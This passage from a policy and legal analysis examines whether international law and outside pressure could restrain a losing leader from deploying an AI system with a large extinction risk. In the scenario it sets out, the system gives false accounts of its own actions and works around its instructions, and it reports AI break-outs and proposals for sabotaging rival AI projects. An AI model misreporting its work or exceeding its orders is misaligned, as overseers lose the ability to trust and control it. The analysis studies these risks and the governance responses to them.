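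It is also unclear what precaution requires when both acting and not acting are dangerous. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, and the president could use it. A massacre of his people would be irreversible too, so he could claim that using the AI system is a precaution against it. The farmer on another continent has a good answer, because the system doesn't protect her from anything and only adds to the danger she faces.

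The duty of due diligence supports much of the same conclusion without the disputed step. It does not require certainty, and governments have had plenty of warning from the survey of AI researchers and the break-outs of 2026. A state that let its laboratories build such systems without assessment or oversight would struggle to claim that it had taken all reasonable measures. Each government would still have wide discretion over which measures are reasonable.

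The right to life binds the more than 170 states that have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The United States is one of them, but China has signed the treaty without ratifying it. A state may not suspend this right even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. In 2018 the experts who monitor the treaty wrote that a state's duties extend to people abroad if its military or other activities affect their right to life in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. That would include the farmer, if a court found a catastrophe foreseeable enough.

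But the experts' view is not binding, and the United States has long denied that the treaty protects people outside its territory. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a case that six young Portuguese people had brought against 33 governments over climate change. It held that harm in Portugal from other countries' emissions was not enough to give those countries' governments duties to the six under the European human rights convention. The farmer would face the same difficulty, and a further one because her harm had not happened yet.

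The test changes again in war. In 1996 the Court said that the law of armed conflict determines whether a killing in war is arbitrary and so forbidden by the treaty. That opinion is the closest any international court has come to addressing the president's situation.

### When a state's survival is at stake

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the judges agreed unanimously that any use must comply with the UN Charter's limits on force and with the law of armed conflict. A state may never attack civilians deliberately or use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets. The Court added that these principles apply to all weapons, including future ones, so the president could not argue that AI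 is too new to be covered.

The fourteen judges split seven to seven on one paragraph, and the Court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, broke the tie in its favour with his casting vote. In the first half of the paragraph, the Court found that using nuclear weapons would "generally" violate the law of armed conflict. In the second half, it said it could not decide whether using them would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's very survival was at stake.

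The seven judges who voted no had different reasons, so the split was not between judges who approved of nuclear weapons and judges who opposed them. According to the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), a summary that includes each judge's reasons, some of the seven thought the weapons were always unlawful, while Stephen Schwebel thought they could be lawful in some circumstances. Shigeru Oda thought the Court should not have answered at all, and Rosalyn Higgins objected to its leaving the hardest part of the question open.

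The judges also disagreed about what the gap meant. Gilbert Guillaume argued that if the law has no rule for such a case, states remain free to act as they think fit, and that the Court had therefore accepted a right to use nuclear weapons as a last resort. Bedjaoui insisted that the Court had recorded an uncertainty without approving anything. He thought it would be very rash to rank a state's survival above humanity's without hesitation.

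A president who wanted legal cover for his AI system would quote Guillaume. But the judges left open only the case in which a state's survival is at stake, and a leader who faces only his own overthrow or execution is not in that position. If the neighbour wants to replace the government and then leave, the state will survive without him. The state may not survive if the neighbour plans to annex it, which brings the president closer to the case the judges left open.

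Even then, the president would need a judge to accept a risk on a scale that most of the judges rejected or never considered. Schwebel, one of those most willing to accept nuclear weapons, said that using them could not be lawful if it could kill many millions indiscriminately and leave much or all of the earth uninhabitable. That comes close to ruling out a 35 per cent chance of extinction, but Schwebel was describing a weapon that works as designed, and the president hopes to use one that harms no bystanders.

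### Harm to neutral countries

The law of neutrality includes treaties of 1907 that declare the territory of neutral states inviolable. States wrote them with invading armies in mind. The Pacific island state of Nauru argued before the Court that neutrality must also protect a state from damage that crosses its border from a weapon used elsewhere. Other states went further and said neutrality must rule out any weapon whose effects no one can contain within the countries at war.

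The judges agreed that the principle of neutrality, "whatever its content", applies to all international wars and all types of weapon. They did not decide whether Nauru was right about what it covers. The president's lawyers could therefore accept that neutrality binds him and still deny that it forbids accidentally endangering a neutral country.

On 1 April 1944, American bombers that had lost their way attacked Schaffhausen, in neutral Switzerland, and killed 40 people. The United States apologised and paid compensation. This suggests that a warring state is answerable for unintended harm to neutrals, although governments sometimes pay to preserve good relations without admitting that they broke the law. Schaffhausen also involved actual harm, and no state seems to have won a claim merely for having been put in danger.

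Christopher Weeramantry, a Sri Lankan judge, voted against the paragraph that left the question undecided and would have settled it. In the *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry*, he argues that a state's self-defence is its own affair only as long as it doesn't clearly harm countries outside the war. He accepts that armies sometimes injure neutrals by mistake, but a government that deliberately launches a nuclear weapon can foresee that fallout will reach other countries. He therefore refuses to call that damage unintended, relying on an old legal principle that people intend the natural and foreseeable consequences of what they do.

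He also argues from the purpose of law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote that law exists to help people go on living together, unlike the rules of a suicide club. Weeramantry infers that a legal system cannot contain a rule that lets one member destroy the whole community, because that would destroy the system too. Borrowing a test from the philosopher John Rawls, he adds that a country that did not know whether it would have nuclear weapons would never agree to rules under which it could perish in a quarrel between others. The farmer's government has the same reason to reject a rule that favours the president.

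Weeramantry concludes that a state may not risk civilisation for its own benefit. That conclusion is broader than his argument about fallout, in which he regarded harm to neutral countries as inevitable once a nuclear war began, whereas the president's system may harm nobody outside the war. If the risk is 35 per cent, this difference does little to help the president's case, because someone who fires into a crowd can foresee a death even if he will probably miss. If the risk is one in a million, it is doubtful whether a catastrophe is a natural and foreseeable consequence in Weeramantry's sense. His opinion was also a dissent, which is not law, and in the thirty years since he wrote it the nuclear-armed states have kept their weapons and still threaten to use them.

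### Self-defence and necessity

A state that has broken a rule can sometimes escape responsibility by showing that it had an accepted reason. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility list these reasons. The articles are not a treaty, but courts apply many of them as customary law. The president could most obviously invoke two of the reasons, which excuse different things.

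Article 21 covers self-defence against an attacker. If the neighbour invaded first, the president may use no more force against it than he needs to repel the attack, but he has no right of self-defence if he started the war. The farmer's government has attacked nobody, and the Commission deliberately left open whether self-defence could excuse injury to a third country. Self-defence also does not release a state from the law of armed conflict. As Weeramantry explains, the right of self-defence lets a state enter a war, but everyone in the war must obey the same rules.

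To excuse what he does to bystanders, the president has to plead necessity under Article 25, one of the few defences a state can use against someone who has done nothing wrong. A standard example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. The British government bombed the wreck to burn the oil before it reached the coast. No country protested, because the bombing prevented a great deal of damage and destroyed only a ship that was already lost.

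Article 25 presumes that a state may not plead necessity, and then allows an exception if the act meets every one of its conditions.

**The state must face a grave and imminent peril to one of its essential interests.** The president's own survival doesn't qualify, but the lives of his citizens do, and an enemy army five weeks from the capital is an imminent danger. Courts expect evidence of the peril, and massed enemy troops are much easier to prove than the environmental dangers Hungary cited when it abandoned its part of a dam project on the Danube and pleaded necessity. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that protecting the environment could be an essential interest, but found those dangers too uncertain.

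**The only way to protect it.** If the president could save his people by surrendering, accepting a ceasefire or leaving office, using the AI system would not be the only way, even though those choices would ruin him. A state has to take a lawful way out even if it is more burdensome. This condition is therefore hardest to meet when a leader is most likely to gamble for selfish reasons. The president may meet it if the enemy intends a massacre and refuses to negotiate. Article 25 sets no minimum chance of success, and using the AI system would still be more likely to fail than succeed.

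The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which he owes the duty, or of the international community as a whole. The second half matters most here. The Commission explained that the interest a state is protecting must outweigh the others on a reasonable assessment, not just in that state's own view. The level of risk the president is willing to accept is therefore irrelevant. At a 35 per cent risk of extinction, he would be weighing the lives of up to nine million people against an expected loss of 2.8 billion, and the international community has hardly any interest more essential than its continued existence.

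The leader might reply that if the system obeys, it will have impaired nothing, so the condition against serious impairment should apply only if a catastrophe happens. On that reading, luck could decide whether a plea of necessity succeeds, and a state would learn only afterwards whether it had acted lawfully. A risk large enough to make a reasonable government evacuate its citizens, if there were anywhere to send them, seems a serious impairment in itself. But the text does not specify how small a risk must be to fall short of serious impairment, and no court has had to decide.

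A state can't plead necessity against a rule that excludes that defence. Much of the law of armed conflict excludes it, because the drafters had already taken military needs into account. Before the First World War, some German writers taught that extreme danger releases a commander from the laws of war, but Weeramantry cites three cases after the Second World War in which military courts rejected the idea. A state also loses the defence if it helped to cause the emergency. If a president invades a neighbour and is now losing, his state can't plead necessity, whatever the risk from his AI system.

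Under Article 26, no excuse can justify breaking a peremptory norm, such as the ban on genocide or aggression. These are the few rules from which states can never release themselves. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a particular group, which the president does not have. In July 2025, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised, by four votes to three, that there is also a peremptory ban on human conduct that may irreversibly damage the balance of the ecosystem on which life depends. This is the advice of only one regional court, but if other courts followed it, a similar ban on risking human extinction would be a small extension.

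Two other excuses, distress and force majeure, fail here despite seeming to fit the president's situation. Article 24, on distress, covers a person who breaks a rule to save his own life or the lives of people in his care, typically a captain who shelters from a storm in a closed port. But the defence fails if the act is likely to create "a comparable or greater peril", and the system endangers the whole world from the moment he switches it on. Article 23, on force majeure, covers events beyond a state's control. He might claim that the system disobeyed him and that he could no longer stop it, but a state cannot use this defence if it took the risk of the event happening. He took that risk after his own laboratory's director had told him that she could not vouch for the system.

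### Who may complain

If the system damages a particular country, that country can hold the president's state responsible in its own name. Before any damage occurs, a country has to show that the president has already broken a duty he owes it. Breaking the duty to warn would be enough if the system is likely to affect that country, and a global danger is likely to affect every country.

Article 48 provides a second route. Some obligations are so important that a state owes them to the international community as a whole, and any other state may complain of a breach, whether or not it was harmed. The Court first described such obligations in 1970, giving the bans on aggression, genocide and slavery as examples, and in 2025 it added duties to protect the climate from greenhouse gases. A duty not to risk human extinction would seem to qualify, but no court has said so. The complaining state may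 demand that the conduct stop and not be repeated. It may also claim reparation on behalf of the victims, but that would be of little use if everyone had died.

A state can have a right to complain and still have no court that can hear the complaint. The International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both states have accepted its authority, and fewer than half the members of the UN have accepted it in general terms. The rest can be sued only under particular treaties or with their agreement. In 1995 the Court refused to decide Portugal's case against Australia over East Timor because it would have had to judge Indonesia, which had not consented. It said it could not rule even though the right at stake, a people's right to decide its own future, was one that every state must respect.

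Secrecy is another obstacle. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear bombs, took the nine nuclear-armed states to court for failing to negotiate disarmament, but only three of them had accepted the Court's authority. The Court dismissed those three cases in 2016. It held that no legal dispute existed when the islands filed them, because the other governments could not have known that the Marshall Islands opposed their conduct. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the Court's president again cast the deciding vote. The farmer's government would have an even weaker case, because it cannot object in advance to a plan it has never heard of.

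If it did find out, and the Court had authority, a case could move quickly. Ukraine sued Russia two days after the invasion of February 2022, and 18 days later the judges ordered Russia to suspend its military operations. Russia ignored the order, although it was binding.

A country that has no court to turn to can still respond within the law. An injured state may suspend some of its own obligations towards the wrongdoer, such as those under a trade agreement, to make the wrongdoer comply. These countermeasures must be in proportion to the injury and may not involve force. The International Law Commission left open whether states that have not been injured may also use them.

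States that help the president may also be responsible. Under Article 16, a state that knowingly assists another in an unlawful act shares responsibility if the act would also be unlawful for the assisting state to commit. A superpower that supplied the model or the chips for this purpose, after reading the director's test results, could not avoid responsibility by saying that someone else switched the system on. A superpower that had sold the same chips for use in hospitals could probably avoid responsibility.

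### People not yet born

Only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice, so people who do not exist yet depend on present governments to speak for them. In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, in which governments promised to consider the needs and interests of future generations, defined as all those that do not yet exist and will inherit the planet. The declaration is not binding and created no body to hear complaints, but governments agreed to review their progress in 2028.

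In the more ambitious Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, adopted in 2023, a group of legal experts argue that human rights law already protects people who will live later, and that states must prevent foreseeable violations of their rights and give them representation. Nobody elected the experts, and their text binds no government. They explicitly do not recognise a right to be born, in order to protect women's freedom to decide whether to have children. The principles therefore fit people who would be born under the rule of an AI system far better than people who would never be born because of extinction.

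National courts have gone furthest in protecting future generations, in cases about the environment. In 1993 the Supreme Court of the Philippines let a group of children sue over logging licences on behalf of their own and unborn generations. In 2018 Colombia's Supreme Court ordered the government to protect the Amazon for present and future generations, in a case brought by 25 young people. Germany's Constitutional Court was more careful in 2021, when it struck down part of a climate law because postponing emissions cuts would restrict the later freedom of young people already alive. It accepted that the state has a duty to protect future generations but did not give the unborn enforceable rights.

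In each of these cases, people sued their own government in a domestic court. A New Zealand court could not order a foreign president to shut down an AI system. The 2025 climate opinion offers future generations a little more at the international level, because the Court treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting the rules that bind states, though not as a separate right.

### The rules applied to the president

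The table is based on the facts most favourable to the president. The neighbour attacked first and means to annex the country, and the president sincerely hopes no bystander will be hurt. He has told nobody abroad, and the director still doesn't know why the system gave false accounts of what it had done.

| Rule | Does it bind him? | If he switches the system on |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the danger and warn other states | Yes, as custom, but no court has applied it to AI | Breached, if the custom covers AI |
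| Review a new weapon before using it | Yes, if his state has joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions | Breached, unless he can show how the system will behave |
| Take precautions to spare civilians in attacks | Yes | Breached, if he lets it choose targets while he knows that it works around its instructions |
| Respect neutral countries | Yes, but its content is unsettled | Arguable, until the system does damage there |
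| Protect the right to life of people abroad | Only if he has joined the treaty, and its reach is disputed | Arguable |
| Take precautions against extinction | Not settled outside environmental law | Arguable |
| Protect future generations | No international rule gives them a claim | A broken promise at most |

The leader's state cannot rely on necessity if the risk is 35 per cent, or even 1 per cent. The plea becomes arguable only when the danger to others is small compared with the danger to his own people. If the enemy plans to kill his entire population and there is no other way to stop it, a court weighing the interests reasonably might accept the plea at some risk below the break-even point of 1 in 2,500. But necessity is an exception, so the state pleading it must show that it applies, and the leader has no proof that the risk is that low.

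Almost none of this is likely to reach a judge in time. The advisory opinion on nuclear weapons took nineteen months, and the one on climate change took more than two years. A lawsuit needs the president's consent or a treaty that gives the court jurisdiction. The UN Security Council is the body that could order him to stop within five weeks. It can treat his plan as a threat to international peace and issue orders that bind every UN member, and it can act in days when its permanent members agree. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, Russia vetoed a resolution demanding that it withdraw. If one of the five permanent members protects the president, the Council will probably not act against him either.

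## Ways to bring the outside loss into the decision

Even if no court or Security Council order stops the president in time, other governments can change what he stands to gain or lose. The risk he will tolerate, c* = (p − s)(1 − r)/(r + k), falls if the AI system adds less to his chance of victory, if defeat becomes easier to bear, or if a catastrophe looks worse to him. Nobody can change his conscience much in five weeks, so most remedies aim to change the other terms.

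### Making somebody pay

A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to prevent any harm that is cheaper to prevent than to compensate. But the threat of a lawsuit does not fully deter someone who could not pay the damages. The legal scholar Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

For example, a haulage firm with assets of 2 million dollars carries a chemical that has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing 100 million dollars of damage. Safer tanks would remove the danger for 200,000 dollars a year, which is worth paying to prevent expected damage of 1 million dollars a year. But the firm can lose only its 2 million, so its own expected loss is 20,000 dollars a year, and it keeps the old tanks. It also has little reason to buy full insurance, because most of the premium would cover other people's losses.

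The president is the extreme case because he expects to lose everything whether or not he causes a catastrophe, so a court has nothing to take from him. If humanity went extinct, there would also be no court and no claimant, and if it were disempowered, the survivors could not enforce a judgment. So threatening him with a penalty for causing a catastrophe adds nothing to k.

A penalty could instead apply if he used the system and won. Suppose other countries seized his foreign property and shunned him, and this removed a quarter of the value of victory. At k = 1, his limit would fall from 35 to 25 per cent. To bring it to zero, they would have to remove seven-eighths of that value, just after his AI-run army had won a war.

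Gabriel Weil, another American legal scholar, proposed in 2024 to make developers pay after smaller accidents, before a catastrophe, while courts still exist and the companies can still pay. A developer whose system caused such an accident would pay for the damage, plus punitive damages for the far larger, uninsurable harm it had risked. Weil would hold developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care, and would require them to carry insurance in line with the danger. The break-in at Hugging Face looks like a natural test case, since the damage was small compared with the risks it revealed.

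The charges could be more than a developer can pay. Häggström's one-in-a-million release, with its 8,000 expected deaths, would do 80 billion dollars of expected harm if each life is valued at 10 million dollars. If such a release had a one-in-ten chance of causing a smaller accident first, the developer would have to pay 800 billion dollars for each accident to cover that harm. Few companies are worth that much, so the judgment-proof problem returns. The plan also fails if the first accident is the catastrophe. Still, even a partial charge would give developers a reason to build safer systems, which would reduce the danger from any system a desperate leader later obtained.

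Compulsory insurance requires somebody to set a premium. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is hard for advanced AI because nobody can list all the ways in which an AI system might do great harm. A drug regulator, by contrast, knows what liver damage looks like and only has to estimate how often a drug causes it. The paper proposes that one group write detailed accounts of possible disasters and a separate group of underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American terrorism insurance already works partly like this. In 2024 insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. The method could produce better numbers than guesswork, calm exaggerated fears and expose neglected dangers.

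*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) examines how insurance handles harm that crosses borders. The closest model is nuclear power, where private insurers would not cover the worst accidents alone. Under the Paris Convention, which covers much of western Europe, the operator's insurance provides at least 700 million euros, the operator's own state adds 500 million, and the member states together add 300 million. Victims claim from the operator without having to prove fault. But the total of 1.5 billion euros would compensate fewer than two hundred deaths at 10 million dollars each. Article 9 of the convention also frees the operator from liability for accidents that armed conflict directly causes, so even this system would fail in the president's circumstances.

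The nuclear liability system has also protected bystanders poorly. A second convention, signed in Vienna, covers other countries, and until the late 1980s, victims in a state that had joined only one convention had no claim over an accident in a state that had joined only the other. Tran expects similar disputes over AI, made worse by the rivalry between the United States and China, which gives each a reason to let other countries bear the risk. International schemes that paid people injured by Covid-19 vaccines worked even in conflict zones, because claimants did not have to sue anyone. A similar fund could compensate the farmer if an escaped AI system shut down her bank or hospital, but it would not make the president more careful, since he would not pay into it.

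### Liability for suppliers

The companies that sell models and chips do not face ruin. They have assets, the courts that could punish them stay open, and their managers have good lives to lose. If the president needs a foreign company's help, the company's fear of punishment could restrain him when his own does not.

The penalty would have to apply to the sale, because a penalty that depends on a catastrophe has the same flaw for a supplier as for the president. Suppose a company would earn 1 billion dollars by selling his government its best model without safeguards. If it had a 50% chance of being caught and fined 5 billion dollars, it would expect to lose money on the deal. A court could impose the fine while the system was still behaving well.

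Current law is far from this. In one of Tran's examples, a company in South-East Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American firm's open model, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice. The local company is fairly clearly responsible, but the law has not settled what the American firm owes. A revised European Union product liability directive makes it easier to claim for defective software sold after 9 December 2026, but the EU abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability. In the United States, a federal task force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

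Supplier liability also does little when a state builds its own system, as the president's did. No foreign court is likely to hear a claim against that state, since the International Court of Justice held in 2012 that Germany was immune from Italian lawsuits even over Nazi war crimes. Nor can liability lead a company to refuse a sale if it has already published its model for anyone to download. And a supplier's government may want the president to win. American law already lets the government promise to cover defence contractors' losses from unusually hazardous work, and a superpower backing one side in a war could use such a promise to remove the deterrent.

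### Offering a way out

Foreign governments can raise r by making defeat less terrible for the president. Suppose a distant country offers him and his family a safe home, which he values half as much as victory. With r = 0.5 he has less to gain by winning and more to lose in a catastrophe, so at k = 1 his limit falls from 35 per cent to 0.35 × 0.5/1.5, or about 12 per cent. The table gives his limit for other offers. The values of r are illustrative.

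| What defeat would bring him | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing squad (r = 0) | any possible risk (up to 60%) | 35% | 3.5% |
| Life in a decent prison (r = 0.25) | any possible risk (up to 60%) | 21% | 2.6% |
| Safe exile (r = 0.5) | 35% | 12% | 1.7% |
| Comfortable exile (r = 0.75) | 12% | 5% | 0.8% |

A good enough offer restrains even a leader who cares about nobody else, which an appeal to the farmer's interests could not do. But every figure in the table is hundreds of times higher than 1 in 51,000, the risk at which the gamble would kill more people than it saved.

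These figures assume that he can still take up the offer after a failed gamble. An offer that lapsed when he switched the system on would be much more effective. If he refused the gamble, he would have a 5 per cent chance of victory and otherwise a home abroad, which is worth 0.525 to him. If he gambled, he would have a 40 per cent chance of victory and otherwise face a firing squad, which is worth 0.40 at most. He would therefore refuse even a perfectly safe system. An offer of this kind is enough to deter him if he values the home abroad at more than about 0.37.

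However, the host would have to find out that the leader had used the system, and once the offer had lapsed, the leader would have nothing to gain by switching it off. The host could restore the offer if the leader shut the system down within a day, but the leader might then think he had little to lose by trying it for a day.

Leaders do accept exile. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines flew to Hawaii in 1986, and Bashar al-Assad left Damascus for Moscow in December 2024 as rebels closed in. But the host may not keep its promise of safety. Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, went to Nigeria on such a promise in 2003. Nigeria agreed to give him up in 2006, and he is now serving a 50-year sentence for his part in war crimes in Sierra Leone. The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric found that leaders responsible for atrocities used to flee abroad about as often as other leaders, but became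 about six times less likely to do so after British police arrested Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet in London in 1998.

Libya's experience also makes such promises harder to believe. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. Eight years later, rebels with NATO air support overthrew and killed him. A president who remembers this will discount any offer, and if he only half believes a promise of exile, it may be worth 0.25 to him instead of 0.5.

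The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that when one person's activity harms another, the two can strike a bargain that leaves both better off, provided bargaining costs nothing. Here the possible gain is enormous, since a house and bodyguards for the leader cost almost nothing compared with 2.8 billion expected deaths, and any rich government could pay for them alone. The obstacles are that bystanders do not know about the leader's plan, the enemy has to let him leave, and his own citizens may want him punished.

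Paying also rewards the threat, because a leader who had no intention of using an untrusted AI system could build one, let rumours spread and wait for offers. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and two reactors if it froze its plutonium programme. The plant stood idle for eight years, but the deal collapsed in 2002 amid American accusations of a secret uranium programme, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. A freeze that long would be a great success in a five-week crisis, but governments would have to expect other leaders to learn from the example.

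Even an offer of bare safety changes how leaders behave before a crisis. Suppose a leader has an even chance of winning a war of choice, and she values victory at 1, peace at 0.6 and death at 0. If defeat means death, the war is worth 0.5 to her and she stays at peace. If defeat instead means an exile she values at 0.5, the war is worth 0.75 and she attacks. Hosts can reduce this effect by deciding case by case whether to grant exile, but this makes the offer less certain when a leader most needs to believe it.

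Letting the leader retire by the sea because he frightened the world would also hurt his victims, including families who lost children to his prisons. But a trial can sometimes be part of the offer. The International Criminal Court cannot impose the death penalty, so surrendering to it could be better for him than facing a firing squad at home. If he values life in its custody at 0.25, his limit at k = 1 falls to 21 per cent, and his victims still see him tried.

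Offering a leader a safe place to go will not change his mind if he truly fears for his people. For him, r depends on what happens to them, so the offers that matter are peacekeepers, open borders or surrender terms that protect civilians.

Offers to subordinates avoid several of these difficulties. A visa and safe passage for the laboratory's director and her family might raise the value she puts on life after defeat from 0.7 to 0.9, which would cut her limit from about 6 per cent to under 2 per cent. The offer would not reward anyone for starting a war, and it might also counter the president's threat to have her shot. He could look for someone else to switch the system on, but he has little time to train a replacement.

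### Keeping the system out of his hands

If an AI system adds nothing to his chance of victory, p − s is zero and he tolerates no risk. Outsiders can try to bring this about by withholding the means or taking them back.

A government that runs a model in a foreign company's data centre can lose access within minutes, whereas chips on its own premises keep working after the supplier changes its mind. The United States is tightening controls on both routes for China. Its November 2026 rules restrict Chinese firms' use of American AI chips through data centres in third countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200. China objected to the new rules,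 and Bessent noted that it was ordering few H200s as it tried to build its own supply.

Denial works best long before a war and against small states. But a leader who foresees a cut-off has a reason to copy the model while he still can. Losing AI that he used for ordinary tasks such as supply and air defence would also reduce his chance of winning without the gamble, and so make him more desperate to use any other system he had hidden.

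*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue regimes by tracking advanced chips, building location checks into them and protecting models from theft. For the great powers, it describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that tried to dominate the others with AI, or risked losing control of it, would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

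"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a series of escalating attacks that states could use against a rival's AI project. Spies would first read a laboratory's messages. Insiders or hackers could then secretly sabotage a model's training, and because training is unpredictable, the damage might look like bad luck. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missiles, and finally a wider conflict. According to the paper, a state could not easily protect itself, because an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

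The threat of sabotage changes little for a doomed leader. Suppose saboteurs have an even chance of disabling the president's system before it does anything. If they succeed, he is back where he started, and if they fail, the gamble goes ahead on its original terms. Any risk that was worth taking before is still worth taking, so the highest risk he would accept stays at 35 per cent. A secure leader has more to fear, since she could lose an expensive industry in the attack or end up in a war she would otherwise avoid. Sabotage still halves the danger to everyone else in this example, but only by physically stopping the system, since the threat does not deter the president.

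Hendrycks and colleagues say that their standoff requires dangerous AI to stay with "rational actors". That condition is too weak, because the president weighs his chances correctly and goes ahead when the gamble is in his interest. The standoff needs leaders who still have something to lose, and one bad war could leave a superpower's government with nothing to lose.

Others doubt that the threat would hold even between secure powers. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into claims about a leading United States and a China that fears it. He estimates about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power. If it did, he gives a 60 per cent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplied together,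 these give about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen.

One reason Delaney gives for doubt is that there is no clear point at which a project becomes intolerable. A nuclear launch is a single event, but a country can enlarge its data centres a little each month and never give its rival an obvious moment to strike. He also gives the counterargument that vague limits can deter, as when a pilot does not know exactly how far he may stray into foreign airspace. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further than Delaney and argues, much as Tan does, that both powers will race despite the danger.

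Sabotage also endangers bystanders. If an attack on data centres led to a nuclear war between the great powers, the resulting famine might kill 5.3 billion people, on the highest estimate described earlier. Attacking a project with a 35 per cent risk of extinction would save lives on average unless the attack had more than about a 53 per cent chance of starting such a war. For a project with a 1 in 1,000 risk, that threshold falls to 1 in 660. The attacker has to guess how risky the project is, and it does not ask neutral countries either. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, so that attacks would kill fewer people and governments would not mistake ordinary services for dangerous projects.

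An attack could also make the system more dangerous. Tampering with a model's training might damage the habits that stop it from exceeding its orders, and a strike that cut power to the monitoring room could leave the drones flying unmonitored. Nobody has tested this.

During the Second World War, Norwegian saboteurs destroyed heavy water that Germany wanted for nuclear research. In February 1944 they sank a ferry carrying what was left, killing 14 Norwegian civilians. By then Germany had mostly given up on building a bomb. The saboteurs acted reasonably on what they knew, but the case suggests how easily people can fear a rival's project more than the facts justify.

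### Agreements made in time

Governments that are not yet desperate have good reason to restrict such gambles, but by early December 2026 they had agreed on rather little.

In the United States, the main instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the one-page accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. The companies promised to monitor their models, check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts notes that it has no formal means of enforcement. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials and the companies agreed that the companies would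 form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of December, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027.

Good audits would help the president's director if her system came from one of these companies, because she would know more about why it misbehaves. But the accord restrains companies, not governments that use their models, and it does not cover a foreign state's laboratory. In a war, the American government could also invoke the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets it put military orders ahead of a company's other business.

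In September the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments. Bessent said before the next summit that he expected them to share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A channel like this could carry a warning about the president's system if either government learned of it and chose to pass it on, but the farmer's government is not part of the channel.

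At that summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping called for AI to always remain under human control, according to a Chinese state news agency account carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work.

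If the understanding applied to him, the president could comply with it and still take his gamble, because he would be the human who ordered the operation, and the system would then act without further approval. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. A useful rule would have to specify those decisions, such as each choice of target, and how another state could check compliance.

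The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Act lets the European Commission, from August 2026, demand information from the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, order them to reduce serious risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission can use these powers on a supplier that wants European customers, even if a distant country goes to war. But the powers do not cover military use, and withdrawing a model from the European market would not take it away from a president who already has it.

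Some people want to prevent the most dangerous systems from being built. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence. VOA reported both statements and quoted Trump's opposition to "anything to control or stifle" the technology. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary pause would fail because armies want the abilities that would trigger it and no state could verify that the others had stopped.

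A pause that held would protect bystanders better than a rule about use, since a leader cannot gamble with a system that nobody has built. The history of chemical weapons gives some idea of the difference. Iraq joined the 1925 treaty against using poison gas in 1931. From 1983, it used mustard gas, and later nerve gas, against Iranian forces fighting on its territory. Germany in 1945 had about 12,000 tonnes of the nerve agent tabun and a leader with nothing to lose, but it did not use it in battle. Historians mostly credit fear of retaliation and an army that was unprepared for gas, which may mean that the officers' fears mattered more than Hitler's.

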